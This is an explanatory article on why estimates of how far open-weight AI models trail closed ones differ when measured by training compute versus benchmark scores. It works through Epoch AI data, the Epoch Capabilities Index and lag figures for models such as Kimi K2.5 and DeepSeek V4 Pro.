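# Why Compute-Based and Benchmark-Based Estimates of the Open-Closed Lag Diverge

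## Two ways to say how far open models are behind

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download. Weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and offers the model only through its own products or an API, an interface that other programs can call. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025), a benchmark paper, sorts the models it tests in the same way. "Open model" usually means an open-weight model, and is a looser term than "open source". Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models without the training data or the code, but the Open Source Initiative's October 2024 definition requires all three, as TIME explained the following month.

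Anyone who has a model's weights can run and modify it on their own machines, and the developer cannot recall it. Regulators therefore care how far the best open models trail the best closed ones. Elizabeth Seger of the think tank Demos told TIME that if the gap grows, new dangers will appear first in closed models, which are easier to regulate. If it shrinks, governments have to decide whether and how to regulate open development, which has no central party to hold responsible.

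Analysts measure how far open models lag behind closed ones in two ways. One starts from training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, such as multiplying two decimal numbers). Training compute rises with the number of parameters and the amount of training text, which developers count in tokens (words or pieces of words). The other starts from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. RedMonk (2026), a firm of software-industry analysts, considers benchmarks the only real standardised measurement available, but complains about how easily vendors game them.

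The compute lag is the number of months between a closed model first reaching a given level of training compute and an open model reaching it. The score lag is the same measure for a given level of benchmark performance. For Kimi K2.5, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in January 2026, the compute lag is about 34 months and the score lag is about six.

### A gap at one date and a lag in months

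Much confusion about these figures comes from mixing up gaps and lags. A gap is the difference between two models at one date, measured as a ratio of FLOP or in score points. A lag is the time between two dates.

*K2-Horizon* (2026) reports a 26-point gap on MathErrataBench, which counts how many known issues a model finds in a set of papers. OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra found 77.4 percent, and the best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, found 51.5 percent. This gap alone can't be converted to a lag in months, because that would require the date on which a closed model first found 51.5 percent of the issues.

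A chart by yaroslavvb in *How far behind is open-source AI?* measures the lag by release dates instead. It covers each open model that beat every earlier open model on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of many benchmarks. The lag is the time between the release of the earliest closed model at the same level and the release of the open model. GLM-5.2 is 3.4 months behind GPT-5.4. The longest lag on the chart is 9.8 months, for DeepSeek V3, which reached the level of Claude 3 Opus in December 2024.

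How differently the two measures can behave is visible in a table that Epoch AI, a non-profit research organisation, published in August 2025. LG AI Research had released EXAONE 4.0 32B, an open model, on 15 July of that year. The strongest closed model in the table at that date was xAI's Grok 4, six days older. Subtracting scores gives the gap, and finding the first closed model in the table to reach EXAONE's score gives the lag:

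| Test | EXAONE 4.0 32B | Grok 4 | Gap | First closed model at EXAONE's level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 74 | 87 | 13 points | o1, December 2024 | 7 months |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 82 | 87 | 5 points | o1, December 2024 | 7 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 51 | 68 | 17 points | o1, December 2024 | 7 months |

The gap ranges from 5 to 17 points while the lag stays at seven months, because OpenAI's o1 was the first closed model in the table to pass EXAONE's score on all three tests. A lag is useful because months are more or less comparable across tests, while points are not. But a lag also depends on how fast closed models were improving during the interval, so seven months in a slow year can represent less progress than three months in a fast one.

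A lag of this kind also describes the past, since it is the age of the closed model that an open model has just matched. Open developers could need more or less time than that to match today's best closed model.

### The report that put both measures side by side

*How Far Behind Are Open Models?*, published by Epoch AI in November 2024, analysed hundreds of notable models released since 2018. Much of the later discussion stems from this study. According to TIME, it recorded the top models' performance on technical benchmarks and the compute used to train them. Ben Cottier, who led the work, said the best open model lagged closed models of equal performance by about one year.

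The average covered benchmark lags that ranged from 5 to 22 months depending on the task, according to the summary of the report in *Beyond the Binary* (2026). The best-known case was Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024. TIME reported that it matched the first version of GPT-4 about 16 months after OpenAI released that model in March 2023.

Both figures describe models that nobody would call leading today, and Epoch AI has since replaced them several times. In October 2025 it put the average score lag at three months, or about 7 points, on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number per model. For the period since January 2026 it gave a score lag of four months, or about 8 points. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists longer score lags on narrower tests, with about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly (September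 2026) and six to seven months on cyber capabilities (October 2026). Anyone who quotes "5 to 22 months" in 2026, as *Beyond the Binary* did in February, is describing the lag as it stood at least two model generations ago.

### Why the two measures looked interchangeable

In 2024, it seemed to matter little whether an analyst measured open models' lag by training compute or by benchmark scores. Compute had historically been a good proxy for what a model could do, which is why the Epoch researchers examined it. Epoch AI's *2024 Impact Report* went further and called the scaling of compute in pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large body of text, the most important driver of AI advances in the previous decade. If more compute reliably means higher scores, a developer who is a year behind in one will be about a year behind in the other.

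Llama 3.1 405B, the leading open model of the time, fitted this picture well. A 2024 LessWrong discussion, *Things that confuse me about the current AI market*, estimated its training compute at about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, based on 16,000 chips running for about two months. The same discussion gave 10²⁶ for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra and a rumoured 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. By these figures, Llama 3.1 405B used less than half the compute of Gemini 1.0 Ultra and about twice that of GPT-4. The *2024 Impact Report* counted Llama 3.1 405B among the first two downloadable models comparable to GPT-4. The twofold difference in compute between those two models is small next to the roughly 10,000-fold increase that Epoch AI estimates from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

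The substitution worked because the same model, Llama 3.1 405B, was about the largest open model and also about the best. An analyst would have placed it beside GPT-4 using either its compute or its scores.

### When the best open model stopped being the largest

That coincidence did not last. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* reports that by the end of 2024, the best open models on Artificial Analysis's quality index were Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, and Llama 3.3, with 70 billion. In a comparison that Epoch AI updated in February 2025, the best downloadable model on GPQA Diamond was Microsoft's Phi-4, which has about 15 billion parameters, a twenty-seventh as many as Llama 3.1 405B. Phi-4 was still far from the closed frontier, trailing o1 by 20 points. Any score-based estimate on that test would nevertheless have used Phi-4, so a compute-based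 estimate built on Llama 3.1 405B would have described a different model.

Developers can train a smaller model on more text, so its training FLOP need not fall in proportion to its size. Epoch AI found that the ratio of training data to active parameters in open-weight language models had grown 3.1-fold per year since 2022. (Active parameters are those a model uses on any one token. Many recent models leave most of their parameters unused on each token, which saves computation.) The fall in parameters therefore overstates the fall in compute.

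The change is still large when counted in FLOP. Epoch AI calculated from parameter and token counts that DeepSeek-V2, an open model from 2024, took about 10²⁴ FLOP to train. That is a fortieth of the figure for Llama 3.1 405B and a twentieth of the rumoured figure for GPT-4. Yet DeepSeek-V2 scored 42 percent on GPQA Diamond, while the August 2025 table lists 31 percent for the June 2023 version of GPT-4. The scores come from separate tables and the test conditions may have differed, so the 11-point margin is rough, but it is hard to doubt that DeepSeek-V2 did better.

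Suppose the best open model each year is trained with the same number of FLOP as the last but scores higher. The closed model that first used that many FLOP has a fixed release date, so the compute lag grows by one month every month. The score lag stays steady as long as open models gain points about as fast as closed ones. Two estimates that agreed in 2024 can therefore end up years apart, even if both are correct.

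Ranking open models by size and by benchmark score still gives different orders in 2026. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) pointed out that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, was by far the largest open-weight model when it was announced in July. On MathErrataBench, it found 48.8 percent of the issues, slightly fewer than GLM-5.3, which has about a quarter as many total parameters and 40 billion active ones to Kimi K3's 104 billion. A lead of under three points on one test doesn't establish which model is better, but it does show that the larger one can't be assumed to be better.

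Close observers did not expect the score lag to stay so short. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Nathan Lambert, who writes the Interconnects newsletter, calls it surprising that the top closed models did not pull further ahead, given how much more compute their developers have for training and research. Elsewhere, Interconnects estimates a steady lag of about six months, even though Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have vastly greater resources. If compute were still as good a proxy for capability as it was in 2024, the closed developers' extra compute should have widened the gap in scores.

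### Four possible explanations, and a problem with the data

The explanation most favourable to open developers is that they may get more performance out of each FLOP. This kind of efficiency gain is called algorithmic progress, the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* cites DeepSeek, which came close behind OpenAI, "at least on some benchmarks", with a fraction of the training compute. If efficiency accounts for the whole difference, both lags are correct, and Kimi K2.5 took as much compute as a closed model from three years earlier while being about as capable as one from six months earlier.

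Uncounted compute would make the compute-based estimate of the lag too long. The usual calculation covers the run that produced the model, but leaves out failed experiments and the compute used for any other model whose answers went into the training data. An open developer who trains on a closed model's outputs (distillation) benefits from the closed developer's compute, which isn't counted in the open model's total.

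Benchmark targeting is training or tuning that raises scores on known tests more than ability on comparable unseen tasks. If open developers do more of it than closed ones, the score lag understates how far behind open models are. Epoch AI warned in 2025 that small open models are more likely to be optimised for specific benchmarks and that their real-world lag may be somewhat longer. A 2026 LessWrong post that shares its title with the 2024 report, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. That difference of about four months is a substantial correction to a six-month score lag, but only a small part of the 28-month gap between the two figures for Kimi K2.5.

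A benchmark is saturated when the top scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates models. In the August 2025 table, GPT-5, released eight months after o1, scores only 3 points higher on MMLU-Pro (87 versus 84) but 17 points higher on the Artificial Analysis index (69 versus 52). An open model can therefore come within a few points of the leaders on a saturated test and still be well behind them on harder work.

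Another problem with the compute comparison is that many developers of closed models publish neither parameter counts nor training FLOP, so analysts have to infer them. Epoch AI recorded 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GLM-4, an earlier Z.ai model, based on ten trillion training tokens, which the developer had disclosed, and 200 billion parameters, which was someone's speculative estimate. The entry's notes also mention how close GLM-4's performance was to that of the leading models. When analysts go further and infer a closed model's compute from its benchmark scores, the resulting compute lag is the benchmark lag expressed in a different unit, so comparing the two is not an independent check.

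## Measuring the lag in training compute

Measuring an open model's compute lag requires its training FLOP and a dated record of the largest closed training run so far. Epoch AI keeps a table of several hundred models with release dates and, where available, compute figures. The May 2026 version lists Kimi K2.5 at 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The first closed model above that is GPT-4, at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which OpenAI released on 14 March 2023. Kimi K2.5 came out on 27 January 2026, so its compute lag is 34 months.

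The subtraction is easy. Getting the two FLOP figures is harder, and so is deciding which open model to start from.

### Counting from parameters and tokens

Where a developer discloses the size of a model and the amount of training text, the count takes one line:

C = 6 × N × D

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Two are used to make a prediction, by multiplying the parameter by an input and adding the result to a running sum. About four more are used to work out how to adjust the parameter afterwards. The formula is approximate because it ignores smaller computations, such as comparing the tokens of a long text with one another. It also counts only the tokens in D, so it leaves out the compute used for reinforcement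 learning and any teacher model.

The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on Kimi K2.5's predecessor, has both inputs: 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens.

6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (1.55 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Epoch AI's table has the same figure.

N has to be the number of active parameters. Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters in total, and using that number in the formula would give 9.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 31 times too much. The first closed model above that level is xAI's Grok 3, from February 2025, so Kimi K2 would seem to lag by 5 months instead of 28. This mistake is easy to make because announcements tend to give the total first.

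Moonshot AI made Kimi K2.5 by training Kimi K2 on roughly 15 trillion more tokens of text and images, so its compute estimate has to include both training runs. Together, they come to 30.5 trillion tokens and about 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to Epoch AI's figure of 5.8 × 10²⁴.

### Counting from hardware and time

Where N or D is secret, an analyst who knows what hardware the developer used and for how long has another way to the same quantity:

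C = number of chips × seconds of training × peak FLOP per second of one chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips reach, which is always well below 100 percent because they spend time waiting for data and for each other.

The LessWrong estimate for Llama 3.1 405B, 4 × 10²⁵ operations, is based on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for about two months. Each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so together they could have done at most 8.3 × 10²⁵ in 60 days. The estimate therefore implies that they ran at roughly half their peak speed. Epoch AI's figure for the same model is 3.8 × 10²⁵, only 5 percent lower.

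Such close agreement is unusual, and it depends on Meta having disclosed details of the run. When a developer keeps those details secret, an analyst may have to guess the number of chips, the duration and the utilisation, and the errors multiply. If each guess is 50% too high, the result is about 3.4 times the true value. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size or training compute, so Epoch AI labels its GPT-4 estimate "likely", one level below the "confident" it gives Llama 3.1 405B.

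### Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro against the closed record

The record below draws on Epoch AI's table and starts in 2022. A closed model appears only if its training compute figure exceeded that of every earlier closed model.

| Date | Closed model | Training compute (FLOP) | Epoch AI's label | Increase over the previous record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | text-davinci-002 (GPT-3.5) | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | Speculative | |
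| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Likely | 8-fold |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | 1.3-fold |
| August 2024 | Grok-2 | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | Confident | 1.1-fold |
| February 2025 | Grok 3 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | Likely | 12-fold |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | Likely | 1.1-fold |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Speculative | 1.3-fold |

GPT-4 is the counterpart of any open model trained with between 2.6 × 10²⁴ and 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That includes DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was released on 24 April 2026 and trained with 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Its compute lag is therefore 37 months, three months longer than Kimi K2.5's, although V4 Pro used two thirds more compute.

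No closed model appears to have passed these levels before GPT-4. The largest earlier entries are text-davinci-002 and Google's PaLM (2.5 × 10²⁴, April 2022), and Kimi K2.5 used more than twice as much compute as either. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, from November 2022, has no compute figure. If it used more than Kimi K2.5, the lag would be 38 months, so missing data from this period could only mean a longer lag.

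The 34-month lag would also stay the same if the GPT-4 estimate had a fairly large error. GPT-4 would fall below Kimi K2.5 only if its estimate were more than 3.6 times too high, and below DeepSeek V4 Pro only if it were more than 2.2 times too high. The next closed model with a high enough compute figure is Mistral Large, from February 2024, which would reduce the lag to 23 months for Kimi K2.5 and 26 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Both are still several times Kimi K2.5's score lag.

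The lag also depends on the reference point. In measuring score lags, scaling01 points out that an open model almost never exactly matches a closed one, so the analyst can count from the closed model just above it, the one just below it, or a fitted line. Kimi K2.5's training compute falls between that of text-davinci-002 and GPT-4. Counting from GPT-4 gives the usual figure of 34 months, which is the most generous to the open model, while counting from text-davinci-002 gives 46. If compute grew exponentially at a steady rate between the two, it reached Kimi K2.5's level in August 2022, for a lag of about 42 months.

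### Choosing the open model

The choice of open model moves the answer much more than any of this:

| Open model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | First closed model above it | Compute lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Grok 3, February 2025 | 7 months ahead |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | GPT-4, March 2023 | 21 months |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | text-davinci-002, March 2022 | 37 months |
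| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | GPT-4, March 2023 | 28 months |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | GPT-4, March 2023 | 34 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | GPT-4, March 2023 | 37 months |

By these figures, Llama 3.1 405B was the largest training run, open or closed, when Meta released it. Five months later, DeepSeek-V3 scored higher on the ECI (133 against 129) with less than a tenth of the compute. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 with about a seventh of Llama's compute. The compute lag of the best open model therefore jumped from below zero to 21 months between July and December 2024, even though open models were improving.

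The "7 months ahead" figure is doubtful, though, because Epoch AI has no compute figure for Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro. All three came out before Llama 3.1 405B, and any of them may have used more training compute. If the LessWrong estimate of 10²⁶ FLOP for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which Google announced in December 2023, is right, Llama 3.1 405B was between seven and eight months behind rather than seven ahead.

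Earlier open models had also used as much training compute as Kimi K2.5. Llama 3 70B used more, at 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and Meta released it in April 2024, 13 months after GPT-4. Open models took 16 months to pass GPT-4's training compute, with Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, and the same time to match its performance.

So the 34 months apply only to Kimi K2.5 and don't measure how long open developers as a group took to afford a run of that size. A comparison based on the largest open run would start from Llama 3.1 405B, since no later open model with a figure in the May 2026 table exceeds it. Closed models had passed its level by February 2025 at the latest, so by this measure open developers were at least 15 months behind in May 2026.

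### Kimi K3 and the missing token count

genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* recounts Moonshot AI's argument that open developers spent the past two years improving reinforcement learning and the use of compute after release, while most of their models stayed at around a trillion parameters.

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights by 27 July (*Kimi K3*, 2026). They came out on 26 July, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on model architectures.

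Nobody could apply the formula on launch day because Moonshot AI had not disclosed the number of active parameters, as *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* noted. The later model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, puts it at 104 billion. The number of training tokens is still missing, even from genaiassembling's detailed account of the technical report, so K3's training compute cannot be counted. Moonshot AI claims that K3's training was about 2.5 times as efficient as the previous generation's, but this figure measures improvement per FLOP and cannot be used to count FLOP.

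It is still possible to say what the lag would be for a given number of tokens. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 49 billion active parameters, so Epoch AI's figure of 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP corresponds to about 33 trillion tokens. If Moonshot AI trained K3 on the same number, it took 2.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 2 percent below the estimate for GPT-4. Here is how the lag of K3 depends on the assumption:

| Assumed training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | First closed model above it in the table | Compute lag |
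|---|---|---|---|
| 15.5 trillion (as for Kimi K2) | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | GPT-4 | 40 months |
| 30.5 trillion (as for Kimi K2.5) | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | GPT-4 | 40 months |
| 33 trillion (as for DeepSeek V4 Pro) | 2.06 × 10²⁵ | GPT-4 | 40 months |
| 35 trillion | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25 months |

Between the last two rows, a 6 percent increase in training text shortens the estimated lag by 15 months. The lower estimate is also uncertain because it depends on a speculative entry for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With Gemini 1.0 Ultra in the record, it would be 32 months. Until Moonshot AI or someone else supplies a token count, the most precise estimate the evidence supports is about 25 to 40 months, and even that assumes K3 did not use far more text than its predecessors.

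GLM-5.3's compute lag is easier to estimate, despite the same lack of data. With 40 billion active parameters, the model would have needed almost 90 trillion training tokens to exceed GPT-4's compute. That seems unlikely, so its lag probably also runs from March 2023, unless it used less compute than GPT-3.5.

### Missing and speculative figures for closed models

Compute data on closed models are worse for more recent releases. Epoch AI's May 2026 table has no compute figure for GPT-5.1 through GPT-5.5, any Gemini model, or any Claude model after 3.7 Sonnet. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max is one of the few closed models from after August 2025 with a figure (1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP). Epoch AI labels that estimate speculative, along with those for GPT-5 (6.6 × 10²⁵) and Grok 4 (5.0 × 10²⁶).

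Other sources don't supply the missing data. scaling01 repeats a rumour that Anthropic's Mythos has 10 trillion parameters. Even if true, this would be the total parameter count, which can't be converted to training FLOP without the number of active parameters and training tokens.

This doesn't affect the lag measured for Kimi K2.5, because closed developers passed its level of training compute in 2023 and their later models don't change that date. But it makes the current gap in compute hard to measure. Kimi K2.5 used 1/11 of the compute of GPT-5, 1/66 of GPT-4.5's and 1/86 of Grok 4's. All three closed models came out within six months of each other, and two of the three figures are speculative.

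### Why uneven growth makes months fragile

GPT-5 doesn't appear in the record above because it probably took only about a sixth of the compute of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released less than six months earlier. A record never falls, so it doesn't show this drop. An analyst who instead compared open models with OpenAI's current flagship would have seen the gap shrink almost sixfold in August 2025, even with no change in the open models.

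The steps in the closed-compute record matter even more. Closed compute rose 8-fold with GPT-4, then by less than half over the next 17 months, then 12-fold with Grok 3. An open model released on the same day as Kimi K2.5 would have a lag of 34 months if it was trained with 2.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. With about 50% more compute, 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, its lag would be 11 months, because the first closed model above that level is Grok 3. Ten times more compute than that would still give a lag of 11 months. Llama 4 Maverick shows the same effect at the lower end. It used a third less compute than DeepSeek-V3, which put it below GPT-3.5 and made its lag 16 months longer.

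A ratio of FLOP has no such jumps. It is less vivid than a number of months, but anyone who quotes the 34-month figure should probably also report that Kimi K2.5 used a little over a quarter of GPT-4's estimated training compute.

### Growth trends and the comparison with China

The remaining option is to replace the steps with a trend line. In a January 2025 comparison, Epoch AI separated models with at least one developer headquartered in China from all others and fitted a trend line to each group. For each group, it took the models that were among the ten largest by training compute when released, then kept only the language and multimodal models from 2018 onwards. This left 49 Chinese models and 60 others. The compute figures for a few of them were inferred from benchmark scores.

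Training compute grew 4.8-fold a year outside China, but growth in China slowed to 2.9-fold a year in late 2021. Epoch AI projected that at this slower pace, Chinese developers would need about two years to reach the level developers elsewhere had already reached.

These rates depend on choices that reasonable analysts could make differently. When Epoch AI used only the largest model at each date instead of the top ten, it got rates of 3.1-fold in China and 4.2-fold elsewhere. A stricter statistical rule for selecting the shape of the trend gave 3.5-fold and 4.3-fold, and shortened the projection from two years to one and a half.

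"Catch-up" is also a misleading word for what Epoch AI projected. At 2.9-fold growth a year, Chinese developers would need two years to reach the level that others had in January 2025, which was about 8 times their own. In those two years, the trend outside China would rise another 23-fold. The others had covered the same 8-fold gap in only about 16 months, because their compute grew 4.8-fold a year. Those 16 months are the lag as of January 2025, and they, unlike the two years, are comparable with the compute lags above.

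A trend line does not remove the uncertainty for Kimi K2.5 either. If closed models' training compute grows at a constant 4.8-fold a year, a line through Grok 4 crossed Kimi K2.5's level 41 months before Kimi K2.5 came out, while a line through GPT-5 crossed it only 24 months before. Using the trend line makes the lag depend on speculative compute estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 instead of a tolerable one for GPT-4.

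The China study is now dated, and it compared Chinese models with non-Chinese ones rather than open models with closed ones. The non-Chinese group included the open Llama 3.1 405B, and some Chinese developers keep their largest models closed, as Alibaba does with Qwen3-Max. The study still gives a growth rate to compare with later open releases, most of which come from China. DeepSeek's training compute grew from 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for V3 in December 2024 to 9.7 × 10²⁴ for V4 Pro sixteen months later, or about 2.2-fold a year. That is slower than even the 2.9-fold trend, though two models from one developer are a poor sample.

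## Measuring the lag in benchmark scores

The lag on one benchmark is the time between the first closed model to reach a chosen score and the first open model to do so, measured by release date. At 74 percent on GPQA Diamond, the lag between o1 and EXAONE 4.0 32B is seven months, but it would be shorter if another open model reached that score before EXAONE.

This only works until the test saturates. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, point out that a benchmark can't rank models that score near zero either, and that models spend very little time between the two extremes. Anyone tracking the lag over several years therefore has to change tests and find a way to compare scores on the old test with scores on the new one.

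### How the ECI joins many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index does this with one curve for all tests. Ho and colleagues compare it to chess, where both players and puzzles can have a rating. Each model gets a capability, and each benchmark gets a difficulty and a slope. The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* turns these into an expected score:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, or ECI. D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and α is the slope, which sets how fast scores rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent.

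Epoch AI illustrates the slope with WeirdML (unusual machine-learning tasks) and ARC-AGI (visual puzzles), which both have a difficulty of 145.4. The row for 148.2, Kimi K2.5's ECI in May 2026, follows from the formula:

| ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 148.2 | 56% | 64% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

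The formula also gives a model's capability from its score. A model tested only on WeirdML that scored 39 percent would have a capability of 140, and one tested only on ARC-AGI that scored 72 percent would have a capability of 150. The index can compare the two models even though they have no test in common, because the results of other models that took both tests show how difficult one test is relative to the other. In practice, Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, and leaves out any model with fewer than four scores.

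Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks, and the index covers 264 models. Before fitting the curve, Epoch AI rescales multiple-choice tests so that random guessing counts as zero, and corrects for known faulty questions so that the best achievable result counts as 100 percent. If a model has scores from several settings on the same test, such as short and long reasoning, only the highest counts. A model's ECI therefore reflects its best performance, which may cost more than most users would pay.

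ECI scores are relative to two reference points that Epoch AI chose, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A ten-point rise is meant to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. A single score also hides differences between kinds of ability, so a model that is excellent in one narrow field may get a low ECI.

The ECI is calculated only from benchmark results, and Epoch AI assumes nothing about how capability relates to training compute, release date or developer. In the May 2026 table, Kimi K2.5 scores slightly higher than Grok 4 (148.2 against 147.4), although Epoch AI estimates that it used 1/86 of the compute. An index that took compute as an input would have put those two scores further apart. Because the ECI doesn't, a score lag based on it is independent of the compute lag, and the two can differ.

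### Epoch AI's rule for when an open model has caught up

ECI scores are estimates, so an open model that scores half a point less than a closed one may really be just as good. Epoch AI allowed for this in its May 2026 estimate of the lag. The procedure had five steps:

1. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, take the open model with the highest ECI at that date.
2. Draw a random sample from the full set of benchmark scores, with replacement, so that some scores appear twice and others not at all. Fit the index again to this sample, and repeat many times. This is called bootstrapping.
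3. Within each sample, compare the open model's ECI with that of every model that has ever held the overall record. The comparison is paired, meaning that both scores come from the same sample.
4. Count the open model as having caught up with a record holder if it scores higher in at least 5 percent of the samples.
5. Find the most recent date on which the record holder was a model that the open one had caught up with. The lag for that day is the time since then.

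The lag averaged four months over all the days. Epoch AI also measured the gap in points and found an average of 8, with a 90 percent interval of 7 to 11.

The 5 percent rule is lenient. It counts an open model as having caught up with a closed one even if it scores lower than the closed model in 94 of 100 samples, when it probably has not caught up. Noisier benchmark results also shorten the measured lag under this rule, because they make it harder to show that the closed model is better. When Epoch AI required the open model's ECI to be higher than the closed model's, with no allowance for uncertainty, the average lag rose to six months.

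The 8-point gap fits the longer figure better. Closed models have led on the ECI, and Epoch AI found that the frontier rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024. At that rate, 8 points take 6.4 months. At Epoch AI's later estimate of 14 points a year since September 2024, they take 6.9 months. Four months correspond to only about 5 points. The figures differ because Epoch AI took the 8 points directly from the scores, while the four months include the allowance for uncertainty. Before April 2024, the frontier rose by only 8 points a year, so the same gap would have meant a lag of about a year.

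### Kimi K2.5 against GPT-5

Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot AI released on 27 January 2026, scores 148.2. The first closed model with a higher score is GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025 and which scores 150.0. The score lag is therefore 173 days, or just under six months.

Epoch AI's later list of record holders includes o3-pro, which OpenAI released in June 2025, after o3. If o3-pro scores higher than Kimi K2.5, it becomes the reference and the lag is seven and a half months.

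A bigger problem is that the scores are too close to rank with confidence. The 90 percent interval is 145.1 to 154.6 for Kimi K2.5 and 146.4 to 157.6 for GPT-5. If Kimi K2.5's true score is one point lower than the estimate, o3 (147.3, April 2025) is above it and the lag is more than nine months. If it is three points higher, Kimi K2.5 is ahead of GPT-5, the first closed model above it is Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, 18 November 2025), and the lag is 70 days. Both errors are well within Kimi K2.5's interval.

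Those wide intervals probably overstate the uncertainty in the comparison. In an earlier Epoch AI table, which fixed GPT-5 at exactly 150, the interval for o3 was about 4 points wide. In the May 2026 table, which gives GPT-5 its own interval, the interval for o3 is 10 points wide. This suggests that much of the uncertainty is about where the whole group of models sits on the scale. Such uncertainty would move Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 up or down together, so the paired comparison removes it.

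Kimi K2.5 is still close enough to GPT-5 that it very likely scores higher in more than 5 percent of the samples. Under Epoch AI's rule, it would then have caught up with GPT-5, and its lag would run from the day a clearly better model took the record. If that model was Gemini 3 Pro, the lag was about 70 days when Kimi K2.5 was released. The 173-day figure comes from the stricter rule and follows the plain definition of a score lag.

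The lag also grows between open-model releases. By 6 April 2026, Kimi K2.5 was 242 days behind. Z.ai released GLM-5.1 the next day, but by the stricter rule this did not reduce the lag, because its score of 149.94 is 0.06 points below GPT-5's. Thirteen days later, Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6, which scores 151.6, above GPT-5 but below Gemini 3 Pro, and the lag fell to 153 days. A three-month drop that depends on so few points means little, which is a good reason to average over many days, as Epoch AI did.

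### Why other estimates run from three months to seven

Epoch AI is not the only source of score lags. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, a study by the semiconductor and AI research firm SemiAnalysis, put the most recent lag at 4.8 to 6 months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted in days and found Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December 2026, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Most of the spread comes from method:

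| Estimate | Lag | What counts as catching up | How the lag is counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | 3.5 months (published as 3) | No significant difference in ECI | Average over ECI levels since January 2023 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | 4 months | Higher ECI in at least 5% of samples | Average over days, January to May 2026 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026, stricter rule | 6 months | Higher ECI | Average over days, January to May 2026 |
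| Epoch AI, US and China | 7 months | ECI within 1 point | Average over days since 2023 |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | 3.4 months | Closed model at the same Artificial Analysis score or above | GLM-5.2, from the release of GPT-5.4 |
| Cloutier and colleagues, August 2026 | 4.8 and 6 months | Higher score on four chosen benchmarks | From the releases of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | 3.1 months | Reaching an earlier closed score | Kimi K3.1 Pro, as of 3 December |

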